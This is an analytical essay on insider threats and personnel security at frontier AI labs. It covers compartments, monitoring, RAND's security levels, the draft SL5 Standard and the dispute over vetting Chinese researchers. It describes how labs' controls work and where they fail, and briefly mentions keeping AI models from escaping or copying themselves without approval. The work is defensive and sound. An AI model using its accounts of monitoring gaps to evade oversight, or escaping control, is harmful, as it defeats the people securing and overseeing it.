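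Need-to-know compartments divide a lab's secrets so that employees learn only what their work requires. Suppose a lab has 600 researchers and 12 important secrets. If everyone knows everything, one spy can give away all 12. If each researcher knows one secret, except for 30 managers who know them all, a spy in a random job can give away about 1.6 on average (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 12). But a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit one of the 30 managers, so the lab has to divide their knowledge too, or protect them more carefully. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, would train executives to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to intervene when the boss won't listen.

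Compartments are especially useful against someone a foreign service has planted among the staff, because even if vetting missed that person, they learn only one team's work. However, a lab's own AI tools can undermine compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to another.

Logs record who opened, copied or sent each file. Monitoring software compares those records with each person's usual behaviour and raises an alert if, for example, an engineer who normally opens ten files a day opens a thousand. This can catch bulk theft, and the records can also clear an innocent employee. But the software can miss a theft, and Google's logs did not expose Linwei Ding for more than a year.

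File logs also don't show when someone photographs a screen, talks over dinner or hides a microphone. RAND recommends regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, which would be the natural precaution against a recorder like the one Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps", false details that a lab plants so that it can trace a leak to its source. This is one of the few controls that might trace a secret someone passed on from memory, though false details in research documents can also mislead honest colleagues.

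When employees leave, a lab can close their accounts, recover their devices, review their recent downloads and remind them of their duty of confidentiality. These steps stop people from taking files or using a forgotten account, but the person still has their knowledge of the lab's work. RAND's specialists thought that even amateur attackers could exploit former employees. A lab can sue someone who uses its trade secrets at a new company, but it may struggle to prove that an idea came from its own research. California also does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

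### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups the controls for model weights into five levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
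|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with a second proof of identity; basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; logs of all sensitive use |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
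| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware speed limits; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network, except for public use; supervised access for everyone |

A lab at level 2 can have strong passwords and guarded data centres and still be exposed to a dishonest employee. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at this level, but leaves them out of the level's threat model.

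The levels are expert estimates, not test results, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

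None of the measures in the table depends on nationality. But level 5 also calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret information, and a lab that used government clearances to meet this standard would bring back the citizens-only rule.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for reaching level 5. It is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but their companies do not necessarily follow or endorse it.

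Under the draft, a lab would vet everyone, in a depth that depends on their job. It would assign each position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to custody of the model weights. All staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the lab would rely on sources that private companies can lawfully use.

| Sensitivity level | Main additions |
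|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees; notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the lab |

The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. One of them would also have to take part in approving any operation on the weights.

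These rules would cover Dalton, the imaginary engineer from Nebraska with hidden gambling debts. A form modelled on the government's would include questions about his finances, whatever his job. Chen, the Chinese engineer with parents in Hangzhou, could in principle hold any position. But reporting foreign contacts and travel would take him more time than it would take Dalton, and would give the lab more reasons to question him.

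The draft does not settle how nationality would matter in practice. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices as an open question, along with whether strict privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring. They also plan to build the full standard on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 security rules for its cloud systems. According to myctrl.tools' *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening*, a reference page on these rules, system administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a term that normally includes permanent residents. If the task force kept that requirement, the standard would restrict some jobs by immigration status, and Chen could not be an administrator until he had a green card.

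Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of a government clearance, but doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Their doubt is also one reason they require two people to approve sensitive operations, which still protects the weights if vetting misses one spy.

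### What the labs do now

The leading labs have adopted some of these controls, although most of what the public knows comes from the companies or from anonymous sources. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI reportedly uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. It has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

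Meta's Superintelligence Lab reportedly has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Most of the first recruits Meta named for the lab were born in China, so in this case the company restricts access by role rather than origin.

Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. It told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its IPO filing with US regulators, it said "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

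Companies have a legal reason to be truthful in such filings, but also a reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning does not show how many impostors applied or whether any were hired. An agent could use forged papers to claim to be Canadian, and a nationality rule would not help unless the lab discovered the forgery.

Ma cites data from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces, showing that OpenAI hired 22 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from nine in 2025 but still fewer than Anthropic hired. Most such jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000. These figures show that the companies take the threat seriously, but they don't measure whether the new staff have caught anyone.

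The few published accounts by outsiders who looked inside the labs are older and less flattering. The consultancy Gladstone AI, which worked in coordination with the State Department, told The Washington Times (2024) that people at leading labs took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. One security official had reportedly dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, although a thief would have reason to hide what it had stolen. Gladstone did not name the labs, to protect its sources. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that some researchers still kept model weights on their laptops, which would fall short of RAND's level 2.

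Labs may have improved since then, but outsiders have no agreed way to check. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field needed most. Methods for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh in importance. The paper discloses that its lead author works for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. Better vetting for AI staff was also among the priorities, but ranked outside the top ten.

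### What the controls cost

Compartments slow research because scientists often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. A researcher may spend a month on an experiment that has already failed for another team, or never hear about a problem she could have solved in an afternoon. At the highest level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They expect this restriction to be particularly hard for AI research.

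Like a ban, controls that apply to everyone have to prevent enough theft to make up for the research they delay. Suppose they slow a lab's research by 5 per cent, or 0.6 months a year. Assuming, as before, a seven-month lead and a 30 per cent chance each year of a theft that would erase it, the controls would have to prevent nearly three in ten such thefts to break even. That seems plausible for measures that, unlike a rule about staff, also hinder hackers.

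Monitoring also creates suspicion. Software that watched 3,000 employees and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each working day would raise about 750 false alarms a year, at a lab that might have only five spies. Investigators would dismiss most alerts within minutes, but some innocent people would have to explain why they worked late or downloaded an old project. If investigators looked harder at alerts about Chinese staff, the lab would be profiling again, even without a written rule.

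At the higher levels, the controls extend into employees' private lives. Level 4 for algorithmic secrets includes strict limits on international travel, a requirement to report relationships, and reviews of what people publish. Level 5 adds on-site living quarters. A researcher of any nationality might well refuse such terms if she had other offers.

Colleagues who must report one another may also stop sharing doubts and half-formed ideas. A lab could use its monitoring to identify an employee who had warned regulators about a dangerous model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, and a lab would need this protection more as its monitoring became more thorough.

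### Too slow, and no use against memory?

Hawks can object that the best of these controls will arrive too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* accepts that, on the present course, labs will probably not reach level 5 before AI can automate AI research, when the models would be most valuable to a thief. RAND also expects some of the work to take years, whereas a lab could immediately stop giving Chinese nationals access to its weights.

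That is a good argument for starting soon, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to speed up the work, including personnel security. But the slowest measures, such as shielded buildings and new hardware, protect mainly against state hackers and eavesdroppers, whom a ban on Chinese staff would not stop. Protection against insiders begins at security level 3, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can probably start on that level's measures for algorithmic secrets now. They list a supply of cleared staff among the slow items, so relying on clearances would not save time.

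The objection that people remember what they learn is more serious, because these controls cannot stop them from passing it on. Hawks can argue that the only sure protection is to keep secrets from anyone Beijing can pressure.

Vetting has the same weakness when a trusted person becomes disloyal. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises traditional checks as snapshots taken years apart. Britain's standard Security Clearance can run for ten years before a formal review, and its highest level of clearance can run for seven. The SL5 draft's interval of 13 to 18 months would be a large improvement, but someone of any nationality could still become disloyal and go unnoticed for more than a year.

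Need-to-know rules reduce this danger by limiting how many people know a secret. If a lab cuts the number of people who know a training method from 600 to 40, it has 560 fewer people to worry about, whatever their nationality. Hawks are right that these rules don't settle whom to trust among the 40, and that relatives in China may still matter to that decision. But with only 40 people to consider, the lab can examine each one closely, repeat the checks often and help anyone who reports a threat, so it has much less need to use nationality as a shortcut.

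## Why China hawks and safety advocates divide over vetting

Need-to-know rules can limit how many people know a secret, but a lab still has to decide whom to trust with it. That decision divides people who agree about most other parts of lab security. The split only partly matches the one between China hawks and safety advocates. Some of the harshest vetting plans come from people who fear losing control of AI, and several prominent hawks want strict security standards but propose no limits on whom a lab may hire.

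### Calls to favour American citizens

The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan on 13 October 2026. The next day, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, renewed their argument that the technology industry should focus on hiring American citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum openness and maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Washington Post and others.

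Unlike a ban on Chinese nationals, a focus on citizens would disadvantage a Canadian, a Briton or a Saudi with a green card, such as Alfozan. It would not disadvantage an American born in Shanghai. It also restricts a weapons maker's hiring less than an AI lab's, because arms-export rules and classified contracts already close many defence jobs to foreigners. A lab that refused to consider permanent residents would usually break the law.

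The arrest worried OpenAI staff. One employee told the Post that colleagues had discussed on the company's internal messaging system whether the Trump administration might now press OpenAI not to hire foreigners.

Senator Tom Cotton and ten Republican colleagues take the firmest position in Congress. They want the Energy Department's laboratories to exclude Chinese nationals, including permanent residents, because they do not think vetting is enough.

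### Hawks who ask for standards instead

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, told Congress that Chinese researchers have little choice but to obey Beijing. Yet none of Mahmood's recommendations limits whom labs may hire. He suggested that Congress:

- let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large AI developers, including those without military contracts
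- direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to run voluntary mock attacks on labs, including attacks through compromised insiders
- protect employees who report security weaknesses from retaliation

Mahmood did not explain why he left hiring out, but his testimony contains one good reason. He lists the ability to attract talent from around the world among the advantages that Chinese companies lack. A ban on foreign researchers would give up part of that advantage.

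David Feith of the Hudson Institute also avoids a nationality rule. He wants security teams to look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties and openness. He proposes a lasting agreement in which the government would supply classified warnings, investigators and help with vetting, and the labs would meet serious standards for access and monitoring. Feith's test would catch an engineer who hides a Chinese salary, but it leaves open what to do about an honest engineer whose parents live within reach of the Chinese police.

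Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, has focused on where labs do dangerous work. In a 2023 Politico essay, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, he called for companies to train and test the riskiest models in government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks. The plan was meant to stop models from escaping and keep intruders out. It could also affect foreign staff, because the government, as owner, might admit only people with security clearances.

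### Safety writers who want severe vetting

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for locking down the labs in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He feared that China would steal the methods for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He proposed measures including "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", tests of employees' integrity, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He thought only the government could provide this, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison.

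Aschenbrenner's plan would exclude Chinese nationals unless the rules changed, because clearances are normally open only to citizens. He did not propose a ban on them, and he thought the number of people affected could be small, since perhaps only dozens at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough.

Aschenbrenner answered the complaint that security slows research by saying that a country is better off keeping a lead built at 90 per cent of full speed than having everything stolen. That comparison assumes that theft is almost total. If rivals obtain a share *f* of a lab's progress, and security slows the lab by a tenth but halves the leakage, the lab keeps 0.9 × (1 − *f*/2) of its potential lead with security and 1 − *f* without it. Security is then worthwhile only if *f* is above about 18 per cent. Aschenbrenner believed the true figure was far higher. Chinese models trail by about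 seven months, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because a shortage of chips could hold back a rival that had stolen every secret.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, also fear both China and uncontrollable AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. A senior researcher at a leading lab told them that well over half of frontier-lab researchers were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals.

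Much of this evidence is anonymous, and some is second-hand. A former security official described Chinese students at Berkeley panicking during a power cut because they could not make a scheduled check-in and feared that relatives in China would suffer. If true, the story shows tight control over some students, but not how many lab employees live under the same control.

For a government-backed project, Harris and Harris recommend detailed questions about family and travel, continuous monitoring, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. They would also speed up clearances and have investigators use foreign-language records and commercial data that are not used in the current process. An executive order would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the vetting results without facing lawsuits for wrongful dismissal.

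Harris and Harris still want the project to employ foreigners, since many of the best researchers come from abroad. They suggest greatly expanding the Limited Access Authorization, a permit for non-citizens that Chinese citizens can now almost never get. They also believe that Beijing targets people by ethnicity, including some American citizens, so the closest questioning under their plan would extend beyond Chinese nationals.

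### Safety writers who put less weight on China

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang propose a national strategy for AI. They expect the great powers to deter one another, because each could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They treat terrorists and other rogue actors as a separate danger, and propose keeping dangerous AI out of their hands.

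Deterrence gives labs less reason to aim for perfect secrecy from Beijing, because it works only if each government has some idea of what the other is building. Others have similarly argued that labs should first secure themselves against insiders and criminal groups, because stopping a superpower is much harder. Hawks can answer that a terrorist group could misuse a stolen model but could do little with a new training method, whereas a Chinese company could use both.

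Helen Toner wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but not whatever the risk. In April 2026 she told Senator Josh Hawley that, as things stood, "the AI" would win a race between the two countries (CSET, 2026). To counter the copying of models through mass queries, she preferred measures such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse, which also help against other threats. Applied to staff, that preference would favour access controls over screening only for Chinese citizenship.

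Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, warned when he left in October 2024 that treating AI as a zero-sum race encourages companies to cut corners on safety and security. He has since founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. An audit can find unsecured servers and loose access rules, which a lab can fix without restricting anyone by nationality.

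The imaginary engineers Chen, Lin and Dalton show how far these plans cut across the usual labels.

| Proposal | Chen, a Chinese citizen | Lin, an American born in Shanghai | Dalton, an American with hidden debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckey and Maguire: focus on citizens | Passed over | Considered | Considered |
| Feith: access, conduct and hidden ties | Depends on his record | Depends on her record | Depends on his record |
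| Harris and Harris: intense vetting | Needs a permit that Chinese citizens can barely get now | Questioned about family in China | Vetted and monitored |
| Aschenbrenner: security clearances | Not eligible under present rules | Eligible | Probably refused |

Aschenbrenner's plan leads to the same result for Chen as Luckey and Maguire's, although Aschenbrenner wanted security partly to leave time for safety research. Feith, a hawk, gives Chen a better chance than either plan does.

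### Which thief, and what a lead is for

Citizenship is a somewhat useful test for people who mainly fear China, but people who fear theft by anyone need checks that would also catch a Saudi, an indebted American or a North Korean using a false name. Aschenbrenner names Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists as well as China, and Harris and Harris think other powers have probably penetrated the labs too. All three want to vet everyone with sensitive access, as one would expect given the range of threats they worry about.

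How much delay people will accept depends on what they think security is for. If the purpose is to preserve an American lead, a measure that slows American research loses part of its benefit. Harris and Harris write that falling behind China through excessive security is just as bad as falling behind through theft. Hawks who think this way may reject heavy controls on everyone and prefer a rule that burdens only Chinese staff, or they may oppose that rule too if they think it would drive away too much talent.

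People who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe can tolerate more delay than China hawks can, and some would welcome it. This helps explain why safety-minded writers propose some of the most intrusive vetting. Their concern about catastrophe also makes them worry about thefts that would matter less to a hawk. If one American lab steals from another, the United States keeps its lead over China, but a second company may now be racing to build the same dangerous system.

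Aschenbrenner connects the two aims by treating a lead as time for safety work. He argued that with a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, the United States could pause for several months to make sure a superintelligent system was safe. Toner's reply to Hawley points to the weakness in this argument, that a lead helps only if the country uses the time for safety. Someone who expects the labs to use that time to build faster has less reason to accept harsh vetting to protect the lead.

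### Whether contact with Chinese researchers has value

Many safety advocates think the United States and China will eventually need to agree on limits for AI, and that scientists can help prepare for an agreement. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. People who value such meetings see a lab's Chinese staff as useful partly because they know the language and the people on the Chinese side.

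Hawks can rightly reply that scientists can hold meetings without giving Chinese citizens access to model weights, but strict vetting could discourage the meetings too. An American safety researcher who visits Beijing twice a year and writes to colleagues there would build up the travel and contacts that a security reviewer looks for. A lab that wanted to support this work would have to approve such contacts in advance and not hold them against the researcher later.

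People who see no prospect of an agreement with Beijing lose nothing by cutting researchers' contacts with China, so they regard a researcher's friendships there only as a risk.

### Who should have the power to exclude

Aschenbrenner would give the government great power over lab staff because he thinks companies lack the skill and authority to stop foreign intelligence services. Asian American organisations have experienced that power differently. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, whose president John Yang testified to Congress about the China Initiative, campaigned against reviving the programme, as did the Asian American Scholar Forum. Without denying that China spies, they object that officials looking for spies have repeatedly treated ordinary ties to China as evidence of guilt, harming American citizens of Chinese descent as well as Chinese nationals.

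On that view, a power aimed only at Chinese citizens still endangers Chinese Americans, and the procedure matters as much as the rule. Written reasons, an independent appeal and published figures on who loses access would matter more than a promise not to discriminate.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's Chinese staff but not to its rivals' Chinese staff, which gives people of any background another reason to be cautious about vetting. An official who can decide which employees are acceptable could use that power against a company that refused a contract or criticised the government.

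Leaving the decision to companies is also dangerous. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. A company's security team could use the same monitoring to find a spy or to silence someone who reports an unsafe model. Safety advocates can therefore readily support Mahmood's call for whistleblower protection, though he wants it mainly so that Washington learns about Chinese theft.

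### How many researchers a lab can spare

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. She added that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese nationals. People who accept such figures think a broad ban would seriously harm the labs. Supporters of hiring limits think the labs understate how many foreign researchers they could replace.

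The dispute is partly about which jobs a rule would cover. The dozens of people Aschenbrenner counts per breakthrough are a small part of a large company, and a lab might still function if it kept a few Chinese researchers off that work. Luckey and Maguire are talking about hiring in general. Someone could consistently support very strict rules for breakthrough work and oppose any preference for citizens in other jobs.

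### People who do not fit the labels

If these premises explain the split, they should also account for people whose views seem odd for their camp. Aschenbrenner is easy to explain because he fears every kind of thief, trusts the government with wide powers and thinks only a few people need the most sensitive secrets. Arnold, a political scientist, is more surprising. He has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, yet he wants federal vetting and clearances for people who work on high-risk models, while leaving low-risk ones unregulated. He thinks the danger is comparable to that of a nuclear facility, so he accepts secrecy for a small number of projects even though he opposes it elsewhere.

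Some China hawks favour immigration, seeing China as the main rival and foreign talent as a way to beat it. Mulligan wants a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI workers, whom she regards as a national asset. Wang has described competition with China as an AI war, yet he went on to lead Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which has many Chinese-born recruits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports skilled immigration, also wants labs to be able to resist Chinese state hackers. It argues that companies spend too little on security because each fears falling behind the others, and that the government should help correct this.

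Anthropic is harder to place on either side of this divide. It takes a tougher line on China than most labs, and in September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, even those outside China. Constantin reported that it has set up a national security advisory council whose members include a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA. It also employs Chinese nationals and says it vets its staff strictly. These policies make sense together for a company that distrusts the Chinese state, fears catastrophe and needs scarce researchers.

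A Chinese researcher left Anthropic partly because he disliked its statements about China, while the Pentagon treated the company's Chinese employees as a danger. Views about theft or talent don't explain why the Pentagon accepted similar workforces at other labs. The better explanation is that the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in a dispute over military uses of AI, and the Pentagon used the company's staff as another argument against it.

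Self-interest also plays a part. OpenAI benefits from easier immigration because it wants to hire foreign researchers, while Luckey's company competes with the labs for American engineers and defence money. Either side could still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond what each says about its own needs.

### A question that joint proposals leave out

There is no well-documented case of hawks and safety advocates abandoning a joint effort because they disagreed about foreign staff. The closest thing to an open fight was a dispute between companies and officials over the reported idea of barring foreign employees from frontier models. The June 2026 executive order did not include the idea after industry objected, and hawks and safety advocates continued their shared work on security.

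China hawks and safety advocates have mostly kept the vetting of foreign researchers out of their joint projects. Arnold supported the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill that would have the NSA write a security guide for AI systems. He says the guide would cover vulnerabilities, threat detection, computer and physical security, and emergency plans. Both camps can support such a guide without agreeing on whether Chen may work on model weights. The draft SL5 Standard also leaves the question of screening non-citizens open.

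Ideas also pass between the camps. Mahmood cited both Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI in his testimony, and he praised Aschenbrenner for foreseeing how important lab security would become. He adopted their warnings about spies but not their proposals for vetting.

Avoiding the subject makes it easier to form alliances, and raising it inside a lab can be risky. Aschenbrenner said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's human resources staff had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI later dismissed him, allegedly for leaking information, and has disputed much of what he says about the company. If his account is right, staff could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to mention the risk, and Chinese colleagues would also find it harder to report threats from Beijing.

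The silence also hurts safety advocates. Without an agreed rule to adopt, officials who want to act quickly will write their own, as the Commerce Department did when its June letter covered every foreign person. Aschenbrenner expected a more orderly result, with the government recognising the danger and taking charge of security. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls ran counter to the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

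### The role-based compromise and its opponents

The most common compromise is to match vetting to what a person can access and have the government help with the hardest cases. Khawam and Schnabel describe it most fully in Just Security, but Feith, Arnold, and Harris and Harris all support some version of it. It has political appeal because hawks get counterintelligence officers involved in protecting the labs, safety advocates get protection against thieves of every nationality, and companies keep most of their foreign staff.

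The White House memorandum of June 2026 made the idea more practical by offering labs help with vetting, but the export order on Anthropic's models followed a week later. A lab that accepted the help would have to give officials information about its foreign staff without knowing whether the next order would exclude all of those employees.

The compromise would admit foreigners who pass vetting. Cotton and his colleagues distrust vetting and reject the compromise, at least for the national laboratories. It also conflicts with a general preference for citizens. On the other side, groups that fought the China Initiative have good reason to distrust secret recommendations about named employees, even if the written rules never mention China.

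Supporters of the compromise also disagree about what to do when officials can't verify part of an applicant's background. Suppose Chen has answered every question, but nobody can check his years in Hangzhou. Under the clearance rules that Arnold and Aschenbrenner would extend to labs, officials must resolve doubt in favour of national security, so Chen would be rejected even if he were allowed to apply. Khawam and Schnabel want officials to judge people by their contacts and conduct wherever export law leaves room, which could let him in. If the government adopted role-based vetting but kept the clearance system's rule about doubt, many Chinese nationals would still be kept out of the most sensitive jobs.
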